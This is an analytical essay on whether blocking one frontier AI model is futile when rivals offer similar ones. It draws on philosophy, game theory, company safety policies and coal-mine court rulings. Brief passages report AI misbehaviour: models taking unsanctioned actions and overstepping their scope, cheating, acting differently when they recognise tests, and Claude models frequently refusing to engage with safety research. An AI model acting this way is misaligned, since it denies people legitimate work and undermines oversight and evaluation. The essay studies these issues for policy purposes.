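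The reply is stronger over a longer period. If developers deploy another 100 systems over the years, each with an independent 2% risk of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 86.7%. Blocking one additional system with the same risk lowers the overall chance by only about 0.27 percentage points, so someone who expects this future is right that a single block hardly changes the total risk.

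But in that future, small improvements to every later system can reduce the total risk by more than blocking one release does. Suppose the delay gives researchers time to find a way to lower the risk of each of the 100 systems from 2% to 1.9%. The total risk then falls by 1.4 points to about 85.3%, more than five times the reduction the block achieves directly. These figures are all invented, but they show that the reply also depends on the assumption that nobody will use the extra time to make later systems safer.

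Recent work gives some idea of what researchers can do in a few months. UK AISI found the unsanctioned actions by Mythos 5 in July and on 23 October published a study of why the model had taken them, according to the index of AISI posts. Its September evaluation drew on earlier incidents, and the institute believes it can scale the method up considerably. OpenAI planned to look for the cause of GPT-6.1 Astra's regression and to train the underlying model further. It also introduced monitoring software designed to flag unusual behaviour by its agents within 15 minutes.

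OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after it shelved the earlier version. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) says the delay was meant to strengthen safeguards and that the company had only recently resumed training its most capable systems, after cutting off their internet access. Offline training reduces the damage an agent can do if it oversteps, but it doesn't make the agent less likely to try. The new model's better results on professional tasks don't show whether it is less likely to overstep.

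A short delay may also achieve little. AISI notes that researchers had reported cheating by leading models more than a year before its July study, and that training it away may not be easy. Outside researchers also need access to a model to study it, and a complete recall may deny them that access. A regulator who wants the research benefit could instead restrict the model to testers. The regulator would also have to consider how rivals use the time, since a block that encourages them to race could make every later system riskier.

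### When a developer cannot verify its model

OpenAI acknowledges in its safety documentation for GPT-6 Astra that "evaluation awareness" limits what its alignment tests can show. A model that recognises when it is being tested may behave differently at other times. According to Help Net Security, UK AISI calls detecting failures that have not occurred in earlier models an "urgent and open technical question".

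Such an admission means that the developer's risk estimate has weak support, not that the model is dangerous. If the developer says 2% but the regulator thinks 0.1% and 10% are equally likely, the regulator should act on the average, about 5%. The uncertainty raises the expected risk in this example because the true figure could be much further above 2% than below it.

The availability of comparable models doesn't reduce uncertainty about whether a model will obey its limits. If a rival was equally likely to match the model's capability whether the model is dangerous or safe, learning of the match shouldn't change the regulator's estimate of how likely the model is to be dangerous. A developer that responds "our rivals can do this too" therefore doesn't address this uncertainty.

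Experience with other models can be relevant. If a rival has used the same training method for a year and outside testers have found no serious overstepping, that is some evidence that the method works, while bad results would be evidence against it. If several developers admit that they can't verify their models, the regulator has several unverified systems to worry about and a stronger case for a class-wide rule covering every model above some level of capability.

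Direct testing of the model is better evidence. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company. They confirmed no sabotage, but found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 frequently refused to engage with safety research. A regulator can't assume that a good result for one version holds for the next, even from the same developer. GPT-6.1 Astra, for example, did worse than its predecessor on deception and scope.

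## When every developer and government reasons the same way

Suppose two developers are about to release equally dangerous models, and misusers would do 100 units of harm a year whether they had one of the models or both. A regulator who blocks only one model prevents no harm, because every misuser turns to the other. Blocking both prevents all 100 units, so the availability argument holds for blocking either model alone but not for blocking both.

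Philosophers discussed cases like this long before anyone applied them to AI. They focused mostly on people who excuse their part in a harm by saying it would happen anyway.

### Philosophers on "someone else will do it"

In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), the British philosopher Jonathan Glover imagined 100 armed bandits raiding a village of 100 people. Each bandit steals and eats one villager's lunch, a bowl of 100 beans. The following week, the bandits have doubts about robbing people, so each takes a single bean from every bowl instead. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, and each bandit goes home believing he has hurt nobody, but the villagers are as hungry as they were the week before.

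Glover answered the bandit example with a principle of divisibility. If it takes 100 acts to cause a noticeable harm, each act causes a hundredth of it. On this principle, each bandit does a hundredth of the harm to each of 100 villagers, which adds up to the harm of stealing one lunch.

The principle is convincing because each bean matters a little. If one bandit had stayed home, every villager would have kept a bean. The principle is less convincing if another bandit would have taken his place, because the villagers would then have lost everything anyway. Glover's raid is a good model of baseline drift, where every release adds a small amount of danger, but it doesn't refute the claim that a particular release adds none.

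Derek Parfit addressed this problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagined two people who shoot a third at the same moment, when either shot alone would have killed him. Each gunman can truthfully say that the victim would have died anyway. Parfit replied that an act that harms nobody by itself can still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. He counted only the smallest group whose members would have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently, which excludes bystanders. Both gunmen belong to that group, and so would five developers who offer equally dangerous models when misusers need only one.

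Under Parfit's principle, the five developers are together doing wrong. The principle is less helpful to one developer that knows the other four will release regardless, since holding back would save nobody and might do that developer serious harm. That is the best reply to Parfit, but a government with authority over all five developers can't use this reply, because it can make them all act differently.

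Bernard Williams described a harder choice in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), written with J. J. C. Smart. George, a chemist with small children and poor health, needs work. An older colleague can get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to a rival who would pursue the research with more zeal. A utilitarian, who judges acts by their consequences, would tell George to accept because that would slow the weapons' development. Williams objected that each of us has a special responsibility for what we do ourselves, rather than for what other people do. He argued that utilitarianism undermines George's integrity by requiring him to drop his deepest convictions whenever other people's plans make that useful.

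The obvious reply is that George's integrity does nothing for the people the weapons might kill. The reply is even stronger if a regulator is choosing, because a regulator's job is to protect the public whoever causes the harm. But the older chemist's advice works only if George alone follows it. If every reluctant chemist accepts a post because the next candidate would be keener, the laboratory fills all its posts, partly with people who think it shouldn't exist. If they all refuse, it can hire only enthusiasts, and there may not be enough of them.

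George's reasoning resembles the claim that a worse actor will lead if a careful one stops. AI companies have written versions of both this claim and the gunmen's excuse into their safety policies.

### Competitor clauses in company policies

Thirteen organisations had published a policy on severe risks by October 2025. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of them took competitors' models into account, and traced how the wording had changed.

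| Company | Earlier wording on competitors | Later wording |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | None (2023) | May reduce its safeguards if a rival lacks comparable ones, under four conditions (April 2025) |
| Anthropic | May loosen restrictions only in an "extreme emergency" (2023), or if a rival passes a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards (2024) | No unconditional pledge to pause, but commitments that depend on what rivals do (2026) |
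| Google DeepMind | None (2024), then adoption of its measures "may depend" on other organisations (February 2025) | May reduce security for a model no more capable than public ones with weaker security (September 2025) |
| Meta | No earlier policy | A model is critical only if the threat would not occur without it (February 2025) |

OpenAI announced in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It said it would first rigorously confirm that the situation had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the new policy singled out this clause.

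Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the internal group that judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient considers, among other things, "the baseline risk from other deployments". OpenAI attached none of the four conditions to this step, so a rival's careless release could also influence an ordinary decision without any public acknowledgement.

OpenAI was still applying this policy when it classified Astra as a Critical cybersecurity risk in September 2026, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. It had announced in August that it was rewriting the policy, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In May 2026, it had also published OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. Unlike the policy OpenAI wrote for itself, the framework has no competitor clause. It also measures how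 much a model helps novices make biological weapons compared with a fixed baseline, the tools available in 2021.

Anthropic's 2023 policy committed it to pausing the training of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). The company removed this commitment in February 2026. An executive explained to TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

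Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, the version in force from July) calls this a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would determine how fast AI advanced, and the careful ones could no longer carry out safety research. The older chemist's advice to George rests on the same reasoning. Anthropic adds that the situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for. It gave up the pledge because of what it expected its rivals to do.

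GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* mentions another reason, unrelated to competitors. Under the old policy, reaching a danger threshold would have triggered very expensive measures or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that it had reached one.

People who followed the change disagreed about how large it was. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, an advocate of the rewrite wrote that earlier versions had always included a warning that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The advocate also accepted that people could easily have read the policy as a promise to pause alone, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post replied that going from an unconditional to a conditional commitment was a "massive" change. The clauses that Williams and colleagues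 quote partly support the advocate, because the 2023 and 2024 policies did contain exceptions for reckless rivals. But those exceptions applied when a rival had misbehaved or was about to, whereas the 2026 policy makes restraint depend on evidence that rivals are behaving well.

The new commitments apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace Anthropic's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument for safety, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will match or exceed their precautions, and delay if it has to.

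Neither commitment covers a close race in which one competitor is careless, the situation that originally worried Anthropic. The company says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, and clarified in April that it remains free to do so (Anthropic, 2026), but it has not promised to.

Google DeepMind removed its most explicit sentence about other organisations in September 2025, but kept the view that some of its measures reduce risk for society only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection. Meta includes the comparison in its definition of danger, so a model reaches the critical threshold only if a threat scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Each of Parfit's gunmen would fail that test, as would each of two equally dangerous models from different companies. Williams and colleagues add that it is unclear how Meta applies the definition in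 practice.

They also note how unusual these clauses are. They find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it lower its safety measures because a competitor has caused more deaths.

### Two developers who cite each other

OpenAI's condition that it must stay more protective than its rival is meant to prevent a race to the bottom, and it would if developers could measure each other's safeguards exactly. Suppose developers A and B have equally capable models that each let through 5% of harmful requests, and both have adopted OpenAI's conditions. Neither can loosen its safeguards, because it would then be less protective than the other.

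In practice, each developer has to guess how strong its rivals' safeguards are. Williams and colleagues explain that a company may underrate a competitor's safeguards because competitors keep some measures secret and others don't show in a model's behaviour. A company that would save money by loosening its own measures may also be biased. Suppose each developer believes that its rival lets through twice as much as it really does, and loosens its own safeguards until they let through one point less than that estimate.

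| Review | Estimate of the rival's rate | Reviewer's own new rate |
|---|---|---|
| A reviews B | 10% | 9% |
| B reviews A | 18% | 17% |
| A reviews B | 34% | 33% |
| B reviews A | 66% | 65% |

At every step the developer believes it is the more careful of the two. From the second review onwards it is also reacting to a real decline, and from the third its own earlier decision has helped to cause that decline. The error in this example is large, and a smaller one would slow the decline.

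The condition about overall risk might stop a developer from joining the successive loosening of safeguards, but only if it doubts that misusers switch easily. A developer that believes they all go to the model with the weakest safeguards will conclude that loosening its own adds no risk. Public acknowledgement is a better check because if A has to announce its first adjustment and give its evidence, B can show that its rate is 5%, not 10%.

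A single careless developer can pull the others down even if nobody makes an error. Suppose developer C lets through 50% of harmful requests, and A and B respond by loosening theirs from 5% to 49%. Of 1,000 attempts at misuse, 400 are on A's model, 400 on B's and 200 on C's. Before the change, 140 attempts succeed:

400 × 0.05 + 400 × 0.05 + 200 × 0.5 = 140.

Afterwards 492 succeed. If all 1,000 misusers had already been using C's model, 500 would have succeeded both before and after. The clause is harmless only in that case, but Anthropic and TeamT5 both found attackers still using American models.

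Williams and colleagues point out that misusers can also combine two models with different strengths, which may allow more harmful results than either model does alone. A second careless developer can therefore add risk even after everybody has found the first developer's model.

### Prisoner's dilemma and assurance game

Whether developers can get out of this loop by themselves depends on what they want. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on other people's choices, distinguishes two cases. The table gives one developer's payoffs, which are the same for its rival. The numbers are invented, and higher is better.

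| This developer | Its rival | Payoff in a prisoner's dilemma | Payoff in an assurance game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | Holds back | 3 | 3 |
| Releases | Holds back | 4 | 2 |
| Holds back | Releases | 0 | 0 |
| Releases | Releases | 1 | 1 |

The two games differ in only one number, the payoff for releasing while the rival holds back. In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer would rather have the market to itself than have both hold back and make the world safer. Releasing earns it 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival releases. So each developer releases regardless of what it expects the other to do, and both end up with 1 when they could have had 3.

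In the assurance game, a developer that releases alone still gains customers, but it dislikes the resulting danger enough to prefer joint restraint, so it does best by copying its rival. Let *q* be the probability that the rival holds back. Holding back is worth 3*q* on average and releasing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), so holding back is better if *q* is more than one half. Two developers who both prefer joint restraint will still both release if each thinks the other probably will.

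A conditional commitment is a promise to hold back if the rival does. In the assurance game the rival can believe it, because the developer that made it would lose by breaking it. The commitment raises *q*, and both can settle on restraint. In the prisoner's dilemma it has no effect, because the rival knows that the developer would gain a point by breaking its word once the rival holds back. A voluntary policy does not bind the company that wrote it, because the company can rewrite it, as Anthropic did.

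A law can change the payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma. A penalty worth more than one point for any release makes holding back the better choice whatever the rival does. If the government penalises only one of the two developers, that developer holds back and its payoff drops from 1 to 0, while its rival's rises from 1 to 4. This gives the target of a single-model order a legitimate complaint, but only about the order's scope.

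Developers also face this choice more than once, so restraint has a better chance than the table suggests. If each threatens to release in every later round once the other breaks an agreement, holding back can be the better choice even in the prisoner's dilemma. With these payoffs, it is better if each developer cares about the next round at least a third as much as about the present one. The threat won't deter a developer that can use a new model secretly or expects to build one that ends the competition.

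Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors resembles the behavior of a player in an assurance game. But the company requires strong evidence about *all* competitors with highly capable models, which becomes harder to obtain as their number grows. If there are four such competitors and each independently has an 80% chance of holding back, the chance that all four do is 41%.

Nobody outside the companies knows whether they are in a prisoner's dilemma. Their statements in favour of joint restraint are weak evidence, because a developer in a prisoner's dilemma would also make them to persuade its rivals to hold back. Actions that put a developer at a disadvantage are stronger evidence. For example, OpenAI paused training and held back GPT-6.1 Astra while rivals kept releasing, although it was also under legal and political pressure at the time.

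### The unilateralist's curse

The game analysis assumes that developers know a release is dangerous and are tempted anyway. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), by Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, describes a problem that arises even if nobody is tempted. Several well-meaning people can each take some step alone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery, and each estimates, with some error, whether it would do more good than harm. The step happens if even one of them overrates it, so it happens too often, and more often in larger groups.

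Suppose a release would be a mistake, and each developer has an independent 10% chance of misjudging it and going ahead. The chance that at least one of them releases is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, with three developers and about 65% with ten. This is good support for the claim that comparable capability "will exist in months", even if no rival is malicious or unusually careless.

The 10% chances are probably not independent. Developers read each other's safety evaluations, so one company's warning may make the others more cautious, while a release may make them less cautious, especially if their policies contain a competitor clause.

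Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg proposed that, rather than each going ahead, members of such a group should conform to its collective judgement to some degree, for instance by pooling what they know or following a majority vote. They also noted that the curse works in reverse when every member has a veto, because one person who overrates the danger can stop something good. A group of governments that required unanimous approval for each release would therefore block too much.

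### Why futility supports a class-wide rule

In the example at the start of this section, blocking either model alone prevents no harm, but blocking both prevents 100 units. So even if a single block is futile, the harm may still be avoidable by blocking every model in the group, as a class-wide rule would. An argument for doing nothing needs the further claim that such a rule is impossible or would do more harm than good.

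The second possibility is serious because a class-wide ban, unlike a single block, leaves no competitor to switch to, so it removes all the benefit of the models along with all the harm. Competitor availability is then no longer relevant. The regulator has to ask whether such models, with their current safeguards, do more harm than good, which is a question about absolute risk. Someone who thinks they help defenders more than attackers can consistently oppose the ban, but has to argue for that view directly.

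A class-wide rule can require every developer to have good safeguards instead of banning a product, which removes much of the harm while customers keep access to it. Anthropic recommends a rule of this kind, under which third parties would govern all relevant frontier developers, decide which of them must argue that their systems are safe, and judge whether the arguments are adequate. It also wants to spare small developers unnecessary work. It suggests that auditors and standards bodies could fill the third-party role in the short run through voluntary schemes.

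An order against one model can also be the first use of a rule for a whole class of models. In June an official told Axios that other models had not surpassed the bar set by Mythos. By that account, Mythos was the only model in the class. But the administration had not published a definition of the bar, so OpenAI and Google could not know when their own models would reach it. Publishing one would have let them know in advance and addressed part of Anthropic's complaint about fairness.

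If the body that applies a class-wide rule sets the threshold too low, everyone loses a useful product at once, and no other supplier can show them what they are missing. This is a disadvantage of concentrating the decision, because when developers decide separately, competitors may not share one developer's mistake.

### Developers outside the rule

A national government can't bind every developer. Suppose eight developers could release a certain kind of model, each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly releasing it, and a national rule stops five of them. The chance of at least one release falls from 57% to 27%. If the three developers outside the rule are less careful and each has a 30% chance, the chance of at least one release falls only from 80% to 66%. The rule still helps, but most of the remaining risk comes from developers it does not reach.

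In the earlier model of harm from misuse over two years, nine out of ten misusers eventually switch. Under those assumptions, if the government blocks one American model while an American rival sells an equivalent, it avoids 2.4 months' worth of harm. If it keeps every American model of that kind off the market and a foreign open-weight equivalent arrives after six months, it avoids 7.8 months' worth, about three times as much. The foreign model might arrive even later if its developers depend on drafting. But legitimate users also lose these models for at least six months.

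If the rule stays the same once an equivalent foreign open-weight model is available, people who ignore the rule download that model while those who obey it use weaker ones. Some law-abiding companies may also choose the foreign model, as Kahn's American businesses were considering after the June order. The rule may then do very little to limit that capability. The government can raise its threshold to just above the best open-weight model, but then the least careful foreign developer sets the standard.

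The rule may still be worth having for three reasons. It still covers models ahead of the best open-weight ones, and those models accounted for most of the longest autonomous attacks in late 2026. It reduces the number of systems that could cause a catastrophe without being told to, and the risk from a foreign developer's system doesn't cancel the risk from a domestic one. It can also require safeguards that place little burden on customers, which remain useful as long as some misusers prefer American models.

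None of these reasons makes up for leaving out a country with leading developers, so the argument for a class-wide rule leads to an argument for international agreement. Anthropic writes that countries should try to harmonise their regulation, including their standards of evidence, to avoid a race to the bottom. It also suggests that developers should protect their model weights against the strongest attackers who are not bound by a credible system of rules, while those who are bound need not treat each other as threats. This would give a country a reason to join, though perhaps a small one if its own developers already publish open-weight models of similar ability.

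### Calls to pace development together

By late 2026 several leading developers had accepted the premise of the availability argument but drawn the opposite conclusion. Semafor had reported in February that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind suggested that no single company could slow development without regulatory input. If they are right, developers who want to slow down have a reason to ask for that input.

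OpenAI first acted alone. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, said that the company was pacing the development and release of its models and that its new safety requirements slowed releases. About two weeks later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called for common standards. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that their post appeared a few hours after Dario Amodei of Anthropic presented legislative proposals on the pace of the most advanced systems. Anthropic had also delayed the initial training of new advanced models by six weeks, a decision it said was unrelated to any security incident.

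Altman and Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI systems may surpass human abilities, and relax them as safety techniques improve. They also proposed that each developer demonstrate adequate safeguards before its models pass a given level of capability. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, OpenAI said that common standards would keep developers that put safety first from suffering a competitive disadvantage, and gave as an example its own September pause, which it said had hurt it competitively. InfoCom adds that OpenAI decided to pause without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards.

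This is the position of a player in an assurance game who is unsure whether the others will cooperate. A company that wanted to slow its competitors would also make this proposal, and a shared limit might suit a developer that is already close to it. Altman and Brockman wrote that they wanted many companies to succeed. Their proposal doesn't specify who would enforce the limits or what part governments would play. Developers who prefer joint restraint could manage without enforcement if they trusted each other, but in a prisoner's dilemma an unenforced agreement would fail.

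Trust requires a way to check what others are doing. OpenAI favours using perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next part of a text, together with other evaluations as a common measure. For the first limit, it would focus on whether people can still monitor what a model is doing. For example, a model that writes down its intention to cheat before cheating is easier to monitor than one that doesn't.

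Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for shared measures of progress in an essay on 22 November. According to InfoCom, he acknowledges that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Much recent progress has come from such techniques, so a developer could stay below a perplexity limit and still build a model that is much better at hacking.

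OpenAI published its perplexity figures over time as a first contribution, although competitors could learn something from them. The figures come from the company's internal code, so nobody outside can verify them. Anthropic's current policy would require it to match its competitors' precautions only if it had strong evidence about all of them, and unverifiable figures from one company would not provide that.

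## How courts and statutes treat "someone else will supply it"

Companies seeking approval for a coal mine often argue that steelworks and power stations will burn the same amount of coal whether or not the mine opens. This is the availability argument in another industry, and judges in several countries have ruled on it. American export law also has a formal test for whether a product is so easy to get abroad that controlling it is pointless.

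### Four coal leases in Wyoming

After completing an environmental study in July 2010, the US Bureau of Land Management (BLM) approved four leases to extend the life of two coal mines in Wyoming. The mines produced 230 million tons a year, about a fifth of the country's coal, and would have closed once their existing reserves ran out. US law requires federal agencies to compare a project's environmental effects with those of doing nothing. BLM concluded that carbon dioxide emissions would be no lower without the leases, because other mines would supply the missing coal. The environmental groups WildEarth Guardians and the Sierra Club sued.

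In *WildEarth Guardians v. United States Bureau of Land Management* (2017), a federal appeals court ruled for WildEarth Guardians. Judge Briscoe, writing for the court, found nothing in the records of the Bureau of Land Management (BLM) to support what she called its "perfect substitution assumption", that other mines would replace the coal. BLM had not shown that other mines could easily replace 230 million tons a year, or at what price, and had itself written that the replacement coal would cost more.

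The court also held that the assumption was irrational in itself, because people buy less of something when its price rises. For example, in the high-cost case of a government energy forecast that BLM relied on, coal was 52% more expensive in 2030 than in the main case, and the country burned 16% less of it.

A simple formula shows how much replacement to expect. Let *d* be the percentage by which buyers cut their demand when the price rises by 1%, and *e* the percentage by which other suppliers raise their output. If a regulator withholds a small part of the supply, the share that nobody replaces is about

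*d* / (*d* + *e*).

The forecast implies that *d* is about 0.3 (16 divided by 52). If other mines raised output by 1.2% (an invented figure) for each 1% rise in price, a fifth of the withheld coal would stay unburned. Replacement is complete only if buyers ignore the price or other suppliers can produce any amount without charging more.

The judgment had little effect on the mines. The court ordered BLM to revise its analysis but left the leases in place, and companies were already mining three of the four tracts. An agency may still choose the more harmful option if it discloses the effects and gives rational reasons. The case is more useful for showing who needs evidence. Someone who challenges an American agency normally has to prove their case, but WildEarth Guardians won without giving BLM any data against the assumption, because BLM had no data to support it.

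### The Rocky Hill mine

In Australia, the NSW Land and Environment Court (2019) refused permission for Rocky Hill, an open-cut mine that would have produced 21 million tonnes of coal over 16 years. The barrister Walker (2019) explains in *Gloucester Resources Limited v Minister for Planning* that this was an appeal on the merits, so the court itself decided whether the mine should go ahead. Briscoe's court, by contrast, could only check whether BLM had reasoned properly.

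An economist for Gloucester Resources argued that if Australian mines did not supply steelmakers, investors would develop mines in India and Indonesia, and that emissions might even rise because Australian mines meet higher standards. The court replied that the company had produced no evidence about prices or competing supplies, and that India and Indonesia might follow Australia's example and refuse new mines.

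The court added that, as a matter of principle, an unacceptable impact does not become acceptable because a "hypothetical and uncertain" project elsewhere might cause the same one. This is a test of absolute risk, and it is most convincing when the alternative is hypothetical. An open-weight model that people can already download is not hypothetical, so the principle doesn't settle what a regulator should do about a second model of the same kind.

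The judgment has a weakness on substitution. To show that mining would not move abroad, the court relied on the experts' agreement that other Australian mines could meet the demand. But if those mines would sell more coal because Rocky Hill did not open, refusing it would prevent few emissions. The court still said that refusal would prevent "a meaningful amount", without estimating how much. This weakness had little effect on the outcome, because the court found that the mine's planning, visual and social impacts were enough to refuse it.

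### The Whitehaven mine

In December 2022 a British minister gave West Cumbria Mining permission to extract about 60 million tonnes of coking coal, the kind used in steelmaking, at Whitehaven in north-west England. One expert estimated that burning it would release greenhouse gases equivalent to 220 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. The company claimed that the mine would not increase global emissions because its cheaper coal would replace American coal in British and European steelworks, and American mines would leave the same amount in the ground.

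In June 2024 the UK Supreme Court ruled, in a case about oil drilling, that emissions from burning the oil were an effect of extracting it. The government then stopped defending the permission for the Whitehaven coal mine, leaving the mine owner to defend it alone, according to Landmark Chambers' *High Court quashes Whitehaven coal mine permission*. The High Court quashed the permission in *FoE v SoS Levelling Up, Housing & Communities & others* (Holgate, 2024).

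Holgate separated two effects that the company had merged. Burning the Whitehaven coal was an inevitable result of mining it, but whether American coal would stay in the ground was a separate causal question. The company could count that effect as an offset only if it produced evidence for it. Planning inquiries have no formal burden of proof, but a developer who relies on such a claim has to substantiate it, and officials may expect stronger evidence when the risk is more serious.

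The company had to show that its coal would displace almost as much American coal, and that nobody else would buy the displaced coal. Even on its own later figures, emissions would rise if the displaced coal came to less than 91.5% of the mine's output. The company never estimated what the percentage would be, and its own consultants had reported that Asian demand for this type of American coal was growing. Lawyers for one group of objectors argued that the company's evidence about Australian exports showed only 50% substitution. At that rate, using the 220 million tonnes and the 91.5% break-even point, the mine would add about 100 million tonnes of emissions.

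The minister had found "a significant degree of substitution" in one passage and unchanged emissions in another, then wrote that the mine would not materially affect emissions "regardless of whether there is perfect substitution or not". Holgate could not reconcile these statements. A regulator would make the same mistake by finding that most misusers of a blocked model would switch to another and concluding that the block was futile, because even if nine in ten switched, the block would still stop the remaining one in ten.

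### Courts that accepted the argument

Between 2005 and 2018, Australian courts often accepted the argument that if a coal mine were blocked, someone else would supply the coal. Critics of the industry call this the "drug dealer's defence". *Gloucester Resources case*, an account on an Australian environmental law website, lists eight sets of proceedings from that period in which the federal government, the Federal Court or Queensland courts accepted some version of it.

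Queensland's Land Court found that if the Alpha coal mine did not open, power stations would buy the same amount of coal from other suppliers, so the mine would not increase global emissions. In Coast and Country Association of Queensland v Smith (2016), the Court of Appeal accepted that emissions from burning the coal overseas could be relevant to the public interest, but held that the Land Court was entitled to rely on its finding about other suppliers.

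That was a finding of fact about one market, so it did not bind later courts with different evidence. In Waratah Coal v Youth Verdict (2022), the Queensland Land Court heard new evidence, rejected the substitution argument, and recommended against another large mine.

*d* / (*d* + *e*) does not depend on the size of the mine, so a company does not establish perfect substitution by pointing out, as West Cumbria Mining did, that its mine is too small to affect the world price. A small mine changes the price imperceptibly, and a very large number of buyers each respond imperceptibly, but their combined response can still be a fifth of the mine's output. Glover's bandits made the same error when each of them took one bean from every bowl and treated an imperceptible loss as no loss.

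### A contribution too small to matter

In Massachusetts v. EPA (2007), several states sued the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for declining to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. EPA made a similar argument to the Supreme Court, saying that its decision contributed too little to climate change for the states to have standing to sue, especially since growing emissions from China and India would probably cancel any reduction.

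The Court disagreed by five votes to four. The majority reasoned that American transport produced more than 6% of the world's carbon dioxide emissions, and that reducing them would slow the global increase "no matter what happens elsewhere". It added that agencies usually deal with very large problems in steps. Chief Justice Roberts replied in dissent that new American cars accounted for only a fraction of that share, and that nobody could show that regulating them would save any of Massachusetts's coastline.

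EPA had also said that regulating cars might weaken the president's position in climate negotiations with developing countries. The Court held that the statute did not allow EPA to refuse to regulate for that reason. EPA had to judge whether the gases endangered the public or explain why it could not.

The miners had made a stronger claim than EPA did. Chinese emissions add to American ones rather than replacing them, so a cut in the United States lowers the total. The EPA ruling is therefore most relevant to harm that models do without being asked, which also adds up across developers, but it does not help a regulator if every misuser would switch to an equivalent model.

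### The foreign availability test

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security licenses exports. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria*, an exporter can ask the government to drop a control because buyers can get the product elsewhere. The product has to meet four criteria:

- **Available in fact.** The country in question makes the product or can get it from a third country.
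- **From a foreign source.** The supplier is outside US jurisdiction.
- **In sufficient quantity.** There is enough of it to make the American control ineffective. For China and other listed countries, this means enough to meet their military needs.
- **Of comparable quality.** The foreign product is like the American one in function, technical approach, performance, service life and anything else relevant to the reason for the control.

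The exporter has to supply credible evidence, such as sales receipts, operating manuals or a comparison by an independent laboratory. The bureau usually wants several kinds of evidence for each criterion. Once it accepts that foreign availability may exist, it has to investigate and ask the Defense and State departments and the intelligence agencies for information. The commerce secretary then decides, normally within four months.

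The procedure guards against baseline drift. An exporter who has been refused a licence can ask for approval of that one sale on grounds of foreign availability. But the secretary will not approve a sale that would itself make the control ineffective, and the bureau does not intend a series of small approvals to add up to a quantity that would do so.

If the secretary finds foreign availability, the department lifts the control or grants the licence, unless the president decides that this would harm national security. The president can then keep the control for six months and extend it for up to twelve more, while the government must negotiate with the supplier's country to end the foreign supply. If the talks fail, the bureau has to lift the control.

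### An open-weight rival four months behind

Suppose the government requires a licence to export a frontier model to China, and a Chinese developer publishes the weights of an equivalent model four months after the American release.

| Criterion | Result |
|---|---|
| Available in fact | Not met for four months, then met as soon as the weights are public |
| Foreign source | Met by the Chinese developer, but not by an American rival |
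| Sufficient quantity | Probably met, because copying the weights costs almost nothing, though users also need enough chips to run them |
| Comparable quality | Depends on which capability the government wanted to control |

The criterion "available in fact" concerns what a country can get now, so a forecast would not satisfy it. Even if the exporter filed its evidence on the day the rival appeared, and the bureau accepted it at once, the secretary could still take until month eight to decide. The president could then use an override to keep the control in place for up to another 18 months. By that time both developers would probably have newer models.

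Comparable quality would be the hardest criterion to settle because the answer depends on which capability the government wants to control. If it wanted to deny China the ability to build browser exploits, the August results for Z.ai's GLM-5.3 would be good evidence of a match with Mythos Preview. They would not be good evidence of a match on long autonomous attacks, since GLM-5.3 trailed far behind the leading closed models in Irregular's multistage scenarios.

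The foreign-source criterion would exclude the seven models in Anthropic's replication test that came from Anthropic itself or OpenAI, leaving only Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. An exporter should also report how far the foreign product relies on American technology. This could be awkward for a developer that accuses the same rival of distilling its models, although the definition of a foreign source depends on the supplier's location, not the origin of its methods.

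### Whether the test applied to the June order

Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, describes the June order as the first known use of export controls on a specific frontier model. The note advises companies on compliance, such as finding software that calls the two models, but does not discuss foreign availability. Anthropic did not sue, so no court considered foreign availability either.

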